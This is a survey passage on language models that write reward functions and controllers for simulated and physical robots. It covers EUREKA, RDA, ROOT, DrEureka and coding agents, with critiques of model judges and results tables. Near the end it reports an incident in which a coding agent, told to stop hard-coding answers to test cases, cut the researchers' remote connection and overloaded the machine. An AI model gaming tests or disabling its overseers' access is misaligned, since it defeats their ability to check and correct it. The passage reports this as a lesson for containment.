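| Task description | The benchmark's official wording where possible | A phrase for each task |
| What the reward can measure | The simulator's observation code | On ManiSkill2, a list of 11 observations and extra code to collect them; on IsaacGym, the observation code |
| Simulator and training settings | From the benchmarks | From the methods it competes with |
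| Success measure | Picks the winner of every round | Decides when to stop and when to ask for failure analysis |
| Guidance on judging | Advice on reading the training figures | A ranking prompt with a worked example |

The worked example in the ranking prompt is about opening a drawer. It ranks attempts that reached the pulling stage above those that only reached for the handle, and ranks attempts higher the further they pulled the drawer. Two of the nine test tasks also involve opening a drawer, so the prompt already gave GPT-4 the standard for judging those.

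The success measure is the largest of these contributions. *EUREKA* can't run without one, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what people want and may not exist for open-ended tasks. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good measure of driving or handling objects could probably write a good reward too.

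For the drawer, I think most engineers would disagree.

A single line of code can test whether a robot has opened a drawer, by checking that the drawer is open by more than 39 cm. A dense reward that teaches the robot to open it is much harder to write. A simple test is less adequate for running. *EUREKA*'s success measure for the humanoid is forward speed, which leaves out nearly everything people notice about how someone runs.

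### GPT-4 as a judge of drawer attempts

Zeng and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-4 ranked attempts badly. In the first, the drawer stayed shut in all five attempts, so the best attempt was the one that brought the gripper closest to it:

| Distance from gripper to drawer | Correct place | GPT-4's place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.0205 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0527 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.0589 | 4 | 3 |
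| 0.2089 | 5 | 5 |

The paper attributes the mistake to small numerical differences. That could explain why GPT-4 confused 0.0168 with 0.0205, but it also ranked the closest attempt below one more than three times as far away.

GPT-4 still puts seven of the ten pairs in the right order, but the tuning uses equal numbers of pairs on which GPT-4 and the reward agree and disagree. If the reward had ordered these attempts correctly, the only disagreements would be GPT-4's three mistakes, and they would make up half of the data. The damage here is probably small, because the system rejects an update that doesn't reduce the disagreement, and no positive weight on closeness would reproduce GPT-4's order.

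In the second case, GPT-4 treated the task description, "open the cabinet drawer", as a yes-or-no goal. Three attempts had opened the drawer by 0.0088, 0.0510 and 0.0651, presumably in metres. GPT-4 counted all three as open and ranked them by how close and well aligned the gripper was, which put them in reverse order of how far the drawer had opened.

Adding "as much as possible" to the description removed the ambiguity, and five of the paper's nine task descriptions now contain those words. Asking GPT-4 several times and taking the majority answer might have corrected the sorting mistake, but it probably would not have helped with the ambiguous description, because GPT-4's reading of it was consistent and defensible. Somebody who knew what the robot was supposed to do had to notice the problem and reword the task.

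### Success without following the instruction

A success test usually checks only the final state of an attempt. In one HumanoidBench task, a human-shaped robot has to deliver a package to within 10 cm of a target. The instruction is to walk up to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it there. A robot that throws or kicks the package to the target also passes the test.

Once several policies succeed every time, a search can't use their success rates to pick out the one that pushes the package rather than throwing it. Training may even favour the throw, because discounting makes an early success bonus count for more than a late one. The recorded values of the reward terms don't help either if no term measures contact between the hands and the package.

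Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, address this by having GPT-5 judge images of the robot as well as write its rewards. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes four reward functions for a ManiSkill task or eight for a HumanoidBench task. It scales each term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it, and adds a large bonus for success.
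3. The system trains a policy on each function and records three attempts.
4. GPT-5 receives images from each attempt, along with the reward code and the values of the terms at each step. It describes what the robot did in each subtask and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The system keeps the function with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewords at most one subtask and revises the reward code to fix the main failure.

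A search runs for five rounds, and new policies can continue from the best earlier one instead of starting from scratch.

On the package task, an early policy leaned its torso against the box and pushed it forward that way. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, noted the leaning, and reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the reward for moving the box forward:

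new forward reward = old forward reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

With this change, pushing the box with only one hand earns no forward reward. The leaning robot's contact score, averaged over both hands, was between about 0.14 and 0.32 during the push. The lower of the two hands' scores can't exceed that average, so the same behaviour would now lose at least two thirds of its forward reward.

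RDA's policies reached 100% success on this task within the first two rounds, but their alignment, a rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, was only 0.30. A system that stopped at full success would have left the robot leaning. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for *EUREKA*.

### How much RDA's judge contributes

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with *EUREKA* and with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards, using GPT-5 and the same amount of computation for both automatic systems:

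| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| *EUREKA* | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, the two automatic systems performed similarly, although only RDA learned to plug a charger into a socket. There are fewer ways to put a cube in the right place than to move a package across a room, so there is less to judge beyond whether the robot succeeded. On the four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA followed instructions much better than the other system but succeeded no more often.

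An older model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by rating each video from 1 to 5. The paper describes dividing these ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score. But the hand-written reward for the package task scored 0.08, so the scale must be different from the one described. This doesn't affect the ranking of the methods.

A further test added RDA's parts to *EUREKA* one at a time, on the charger and package tasks:

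| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *EUREKA* | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus GPT-5's analysis of attempts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (the full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The analysis of attempts accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. For this analysis, GPT-5 receives the value of each reward term at each step as well as images, so the images alone may contribute less than they appear to in the table.

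Those values also make the judge less independent of the reward it is judging. The prompt instructs GPT-5 to describe the behaviour from the images and then to classify success using the reward values. For the leaning robot, it cited contact scores that "never approach 1.0" as evidence of weak contact. But in the revised code that the paper prints, the contact score depends on how far each palm is from the centre of the box's rear face. Two palms planted firmly on the box, 20 cm to either side of the centre, would score about

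exp(−5 × 0.2) × 0.98 ≈ 0.36

If the leaning robot's reward used the same formula, even perfect hand placement would have looked weak in the log. The verdict was right in this case because the images also showed the robot leaning. On a task with less clear images, a badly scaled term could lead to a wrong verdict, and the next reward would be written to correct a fault the robot didn't have.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the final grader to reduce bias between the system that generates rewards and the one that evaluates them. The grader gets only the instruction and the video, which is an improvement. But both models come from OpenAI, and the alignment results don't include ratings from people.

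RDA also has trouble when an early subtask competes with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball repeatedly discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket. A judge can identify this failure, but describing it better doesn't necessarily produce a reward that fixes it.

### Separate judges can agree on the wrong answer

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more strictly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, Gemini 3.1 Pro describes videos of the robot during the search, and three other models rate the final policies. The system saves every reward with its policy, its video description and the lessons drawn from it. Before each new attempt, one instance of the language model proposes which earlier reward to revise, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides on the plan.

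ROOT's behaviours scored an average of 4.14 out of 5 across seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best competing method. Removing the saved history lowered the average on three tasks from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video descriptions as well lowered it to 1.84. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test removing only the video descriptions, so it is unknown how much they help a search that already has a good history.

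Their most useful result is about the judges. They also calculated an accuracy score for a four-legged robot from the simulator's measurements. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, while in a pace the legs on the same side do. One competing method, LAPP, trains a reward model on a language model's preferences, and another adapts Yu and colleagues' template system.

| Method | Gait | Judges' rating out of 5 | Measured accuracy |
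|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | Trot | 4.67 | 87% |
| Template system | Trot | 4.61 | 10% |
| LAPP | Trot | 3.94 | 0% |
| ROOT | Pace | 4.50 | 78% |
| Template system | Pace | 4.39 | 14% |
| LAPP | Pace | 4.17 | 7% |

The judging models hardly distinguished a trot with 87% accuracy from one with 10%. Part of this gap may come from the accuracy score, which multiplies scores for survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so four mediocre scores of 0.56 would give 10%. The models also weren't rating speed. Still, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from such models alone can't establish that the legs are coordinated correctly.

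The judging setup already included precautions against other mistakes. The prompt tells the judges that the camera follows the robot. It also gives them facts from the simulator about falls, which their descriptions must match. During the search, measurements override any video description that conflicts with them.

People also compared ROOT's videos with those of the other methods on three tasks and preferred ROOT's in 51 to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The low end is close to chance. On one of the tasks, in which a four-legged "ant" walks sideways, people favoured ROOT even though its measured accuracy was 48% and *Text2Reward*'s was 65%. The measurements can therefore also miss things that people care about.

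### Asking about one quality at a time

Some bad verdicts come from asking a judge to weigh too much at once. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had GPT-5-mini compare attempts by a simulated four-legged robot, using numbers sampled from each attempt. Instead of asking which attempt was better overall, they asked separately about speed, stability and smoothness. They then checked the answers against an expert's reward on 100 pairs of attempts:

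| How they asked | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | | | |
| One prompt, three answers | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, each asked several times | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Guessing would score 50%. The 63% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, because the reference for the overall question was the expert's full reward, which includes joint torques and collisions. The improvement from the second row to the third is more convincing, although it combines the effects of separate prompts and repeated questions.

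A neural network learns from these answers to score each quality, and the robot trains on a weighted sum of the three scores. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, policies trained this way followed speed commands about as well as, or better than, those trained on the expert's reward.

People still set the weights. Chen and colleagues used 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on easy ground, and raised smoothness to 0.25 on stairs and among obstacles. They also wrote the standard for each quality, including the rule that an attempt with clear stumbling should lose even if its movements are slightly smoother. GPT-5-mini is more reliable here because people decide how much each quality matters, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

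### What people add when they return

Human feedback can be very brief. In *Text2Reward*, a person watches a video of the trained robot, looks at the learning curve and comments in ordinary language, without seeing any code. The researchers played this role themselves on a cube-stacking task, where rewards written in one pass had not succeeded reliably. When GPT-4's first reward had drawn on an expert's example, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%. The comments helped less when the first reward was weaker.

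A user's comment can also clarify what the instruction meant. Given the instruction to make the "ant" lie down, *Text2Reward* trained it to lie the wrong way up. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward produced the intended pose. A success measure written before training would have caught this only if its author had already thought of the ambiguity.

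Ma and colleagues tried something similar with the running humanoid. Written comments replaced *EUREKA*'s automatic summary, and GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round instead of 16. Twenty students who weren't involved in the research then compared a video of the resulting robot with one of the robot trained on *EUREKA*'s best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran more steadily but a bit slower, and so did worse on the official success measure, forward speed. This was only one pair of policies, but it shows that forward speed captures little of what makes running good.

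*REvolve* uses human judgments to measure success. In each of seven rounds, ten evaluators each watched 20 pairs of videos, chose the better video in each pair, and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work. The system converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players from wins and losses. Reward functions with higher ratings were more likely to become the starting point for GPT-4's next rewrites, and its prompt included the ticked comments.

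Hazra and colleagues also ran *REvolve* and *EUREKA* with automatic feedback, then had new evaluators compare the final policies:

| Task | *REvolve*, people | *REvolve*, automatic | *EUREKA*, people | *EUREKA*, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 |

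Human feedback helped both systems on every task. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means winning with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leads of 46 to 123 points therefore mean winning about 57 to 67% of comparisons. The advantage is consistent but moderate, and it comes from two training seeds. The policies trained with human feedback also did better on the hand-written success measures, so people weren't simply rewarding a style they liked at the expense of the task.

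### The price of a human opinion

Replacing people saves relatively little time when a search has only a few rounds. *REvolve*'s evaluators made about 1,400 comparisons per task, which is roughly 27 hours of viewing with clips of 30 to 40 seconds. Training took 16 graphics processors about 24 hours per round for the humanoid and hand tasks, or nearly 2,700 processor-hours over seven rounds. An RDA search on a HumanoidBench task uses 240 to 360 processor-hours and produces 120 recorded attempts, which one person could watch in a few hours at most.

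The delay in waiting for human evaluators may matter more than the hours they spend judging. A search that finishes a round overnight has to wait until they are available, and a laboratory with hundreds of tasks would need many of them. Human judges are hardly practical for self-alignment, which can request well over a thousand rankings in one training run.

The main risk of a model judge is that it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the reward. Suppose the writer and the judge each misread one instruction in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same instruction 1% of the time. That rises to 10% if they always misread the same instructions, and the judge then approves every faulty reward it was supposed to catch. With "open the cabinet drawer", a writer that shared GPT-4's yes-or-no reading would reward any opening, the judge would agree, and self-alignment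 would find no disagreement to correct.

Using different models for the two roles should reduce this overlap, and withholding the reward code from the judge should reduce it further. Neither step resolves an ambiguous instruction, because every model is given the same sentence. The easiest protection is for the person who wrote the instruction to watch a few attempts after the first round and again before accepting the final policy. This takes minutes and would have caught the thrown package and the upside-down ant.

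## From simulation to physical robots

Almost all the robots described so far exist only in simulators, mainly because testing each new reward takes so many attempts. Sadikoglu and colleagues trained each policy for about 98 million steps in the simulator Isaac Lab. A physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need 23 days without a break to do the same. At 23 days each, testing the 16 reward functions in one round of *EUREKA* would take a year.

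A simulator can also put everything back in place instantly and give the exact position of every object. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots on 391 tasks. It succeeded 28% of the time with only the robot's sensors and no way to reset the scene. Unlimited resets to saved states raised this to 53%, exact object positions to 45%, and the two together to 68%.

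Success measures often need exact positions too. Measuring how far a real cabinet drawer is open requires a sensor or an estimate from camera images. This is a problem only for training and testing, because the finished policy doesn't use the reward function. A policy can learn from a reward that uses a cube's exact position and then run on a robot that can't sense the cube, as long as the policy's inputs come from sensors the robot has.

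A policy trained in simulation learns the simulator's physics, including its errors, so a search that measures success only in simulation may pick a reward that does badly in the real world. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) report that a reward *EUREKA* found in simulation produced a policy that couldn't walk at all on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. Simulated robots can often score higher by overworking their motors, so the search favours rewards that don't penalise effort. Simulators can also produce false measurements. When the same team trained a robot hand to turn a cube, the simulator gave extreme readings of the cube's speed, so they told GPT-4 to aim for only 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) per second.

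### How DrEureka prepares a policy for hardware

DrEureka adds three steps to *EUREKA*'s search. The first is to put safety instructions in GPT-4's prompt for the reward. For the walking task, the instructions are for the robot to keep its torso steady at a height of about 0.34 m, change its commands as little as possible, and keep its joints away from their limits. An engineer could instead add penalties for unsafe behavior to a finished reward, but a penalty that outweighs the other terms can teach a robot to barely move. With the instructions in the prompt, the search tests the penalties and the task terms together.

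The second step measures which physical conditions the trained policy tolerates. A program changes one parameter of the simulator, such as friction, runs the policy without further training, and checks whether it still meets a success criterion. The lowest and highest values at which the policy succeeds become the limits for that parameter. For walking, the limits were 0 to 10 for friction and half to twice the normal motor strength. These limits are crude because a robot that can handle a slippery floor or weak motors alone may fall when it faces both.

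In the third step, GPT-4 uses these limits to choose which physics parameters to vary between simulated attempts, and how widely. This variation, called domain randomisation, keeps the policy from relying on one exact value. In one published example, GPT-4 kept to the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task didn't involve bouncing, and allowed small changes in gravity to imitate slopes. It writes 16 sets of ranges, and a new policy is trained under each set with the same reward.

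These policies are hard to compare in simulation because each trained under different physics. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the policies from all 16 sets on the physical robots.

### Results on a real quadruped and hand

The Go1 had to walk along a 5-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second. The human-designed set-up came from earlier researchers who had already made it work on the real robot.

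| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| *EUREKA*, no safety instructions | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | The full tolerated ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choices within the tolerated ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
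| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices without the tolerated ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The average of 16 is a fairer figure than the best, because the team identified the best set from the same physical tests. The comparison with the human design also favours DrEureka somewhat, since the human-designed training covered a range of speeds, while DrEureka's covered only the speed used in the test.

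Most of DrEureka's lead over the human design seems to come from its randomisation. With the human-designed ranges, its reward gave almost the same speed as the human reward. The safety instructions mattered more for getting the robot to walk at all. Without any randomisation, the robot reached 1.21 m/s using the reward written with those instructions and 0 m/s using the one written without them, although this seems to compare only one reward of each kind.

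GPT-4 also needed the measured limits. Without them, 15 of its 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and often set off the cut-off that protects the motors. Ma and colleagues counted the speed of these policies as zero, so the average of 0.09 m/s implies that the remaining policy walked at about 1.4 m/s. But the limits weren't enough by themselves, since random choices within them did worse than no randomisation. Two standard optimisation methods, which adjusted the ranges after repeated tests on the real robot, reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s from the same limits. They took 10 and 20 hours respectively, while DrEureka took three.

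The second test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, which had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The policy received only the joint angles, not the cube's position. The human-designed policy turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, about one and a half turns. The human-designed policy and DrEureka's best both held the cube for the full 20 seconds, but DrEureka's policies averaged 16.3 seconds because they sometimes dropped it.

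A third task, walking on top of a yoga ball, had no human design to compare with or copy. The simulator couldn't model a soft ball, so the researchers used a rigid one and described the difference in GPT-4's prompt. In the laboratory, the Go1 stayed on a real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a person holding a strap to catch the robot if it fell. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

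People contributed more to these results than the paper's phrase "without human supervision" suggests. They wrote the safety instructions and worked out some of the numbers in them. In the yoga-ball prompt, they recommended a weight of about 0.00001 for a penalty on motor torque, because the code didn't show how large the torque values would be.

### Other hardware tests of model-written rewards

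In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested their template system on a mobile robot with an arm. The robot used its cameras to find objects and keep the planner's simulation up to date. An image detector located each object, depth measurements gave its position and size as a box, and a printed marker showed where the table was. The planner produced movements that were too dynamic for the real arm, so the engineers added a reward term for steady motion. The robot pushed and grasped objects, but the paper gives no success rates for these tests.

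Hardware results from 2025 and 2026 are still few, and the tests are small. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared one trotting policy on a Unitree Go2, a newer four-legged robot, with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. Over seven or eight trials each, their policy had the steadiest rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs, but the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving them at exactly the same time. The measures cover smoothness, rhythm and coordination, so they don't show which controller walks faster or falls less.

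Results can also depend heavily on the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes HARBOR, a system in which agents write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. On four real-robot tasks with ten trials each, HARBOR policies trained in IsaacLab, ManiSkill or Genesis succeeded four to nine times per task, while those trained in MJLab succeeded at most twice. The HARBOR team had trouble finding physics settings that gave stable control in MJLab, and most of the policies trained there were already weak in simulation. Besides DrEureka, the survey names only two reward-writing systems that generate randomisation ranges, and HARBOR is one of them.

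Yang and colleagues tested reward functions on recordings of a physical robot. The functions written with their map of useful terms scored successful attempts above failed ones about 96.5% of the time. However, the researchers did not run any policy trained on those rewards on the robot.

### Scoring camera images

A robot can learn from physical attempts by having a vision-language model score camera images, which requires neither reward code nor simulator state. *Large Reward Models* trains its scoring model using the order of frames in recordings, so a frame 70% of the way through a recorded task gets a progress label of 0.7. People don't have to label the frames, but the labels treat time as progress even if the robot is only waiting. On held-out examples, the model's estimate was within 0.2 of the label only about half the time.

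The team first used these scores for reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from a policy trained on demonstrations. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% when training used the simulator's own reward. The gain is about the size of the variation between test runs, and it comes from a single trained policy. Each score takes about 0.36 seconds, so the system requested one only every ten steps.

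The physical tests used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. For each of four tasks, the researchers recorded 60 attempts by a policy that had learned from demonstrations, scored up to ten frames from each attempt, and averaged the attempt's three highest scores. They duplicated the best attempts, cut others off shortly after their point of greatest progress, and discarded the worst. The policy then learned to imitate what was left. The table gives the retrained policy's successes out of 60, with the recorded attempts scored by either the trained model or the general-purpose model it was built from.

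| Task | Starting policy | General-purpose scorer | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue out of its box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained scorer improved results on every task, though gains of seven to eleven successes out of 60 are modest evidence for any single task. On the drawer task, learning from the general-purpose model's choices cut success by more than half, which shows how much damage a poor scorer can do. On the tissue task, learning from either scorer's choices turned a policy that nearly always failed into one that nearly always succeeded, so the recordings contained enough useful behaviour for both scorers to select.

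*RoboReward* (2026) uses a similar model for reinforcement learning on a physical arm. Success at moving a toy onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. Rewards given by people still worked better. The same model did less well in the simulated tests of *Large Reward Models*, where training on its scores gave a 53.4% success rate, slightly below that of the starting policy.

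These methods have so far improved policies that already succeeded some of the time, which is much easier than learning a skill from scratch. They are also limited by the weaknesses of vision-language models as judges of reward code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a benchmark of robot attempts on which the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

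### Writing the controller instead of the reward

A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, can skip the reward function and write the robot's controller directly. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code did this for a simulated arm. After an attempt, the agent received images and a log, identified the main cause of failure, and rewrote the controller. The controller used only camera images and the arm's own readings, not the simulator's object positions.

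Picking up a cube took three model calls and putting a can in a bin took two, and both controllers then succeeded in every repeat test. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions and reached a 91% success rate. The first seven versions failed because a wrong sign in the camera calculations put objects 5 to 8 cm from their true positions. The agent eventually found the error, which reward tuning could not have corrected. It also correctly traced the remaining failures to the gripper's fingers knocking the lower cube, but didn't find a way to avoid this. Another agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.3, failed at all three tasks.

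Learning from single attempts would suit a physical robot well, but Kumar tested only in simulation. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) also reports only simulated tests, and its method needs far more attempts. Over about 200 rounds, a coding agent edits a collection of program files and tests the changes, and the search keeps any version that is best on some tasks. Checking at least 87 versions on 70 test cases each takes more than 6,000 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, these would take a physical robot over eight days.

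The finished program runs without calling the language model to rewrite its code. It succeeded in 70% of attempts on seven tasks from the Robosuite simulator, slightly more than an earlier agent that could make up to 66 model calls per attempt. On household tasks with rearranged objects or changed instructions, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 18% for the earlier agent. But the program fitted a nut onto a peg only once in 100 attempts.

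Stronger models have since done much better at tasks like this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that another agent, ASPIRE, went from 9% to 98% on simulated nut assembly when Claude Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.6. The survey also cites tests on physical arms. Programs written by Claude Fable 5 opened a drawer in 10 of 10 attempts with force measurements and in 4 of 10 without them, so a reward function may no longer be necessary for that task. With Claude Opus 5.5, a system called AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve real tasks.

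An agent that can run its own code on a robot needs strict limits. In an early run of RHO, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told an agent to stop hard-coding answers to particular test cases. The agent then cut off their remote connection and overloaded the computer with new processes. They concluded that written instructions weren't enough and isolated the agent from the rest of the system. A physical arm would also need limits on speed and force that the agent can't change.

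Kumar acknowledges that rewriting controllers without large-scale training gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from such training. A programmer can write out the steps for opening a drawer, such as reaching, gripping and pulling. Balancing on a yoga ball takes constant small corrections at 12 joints, and turning an unseen cube takes them at 16. A policy can learn these corrections over millions of simulated steps, but they are very hard to write as rules. None of the tasks in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* or *RHO* requires this kind of skill.
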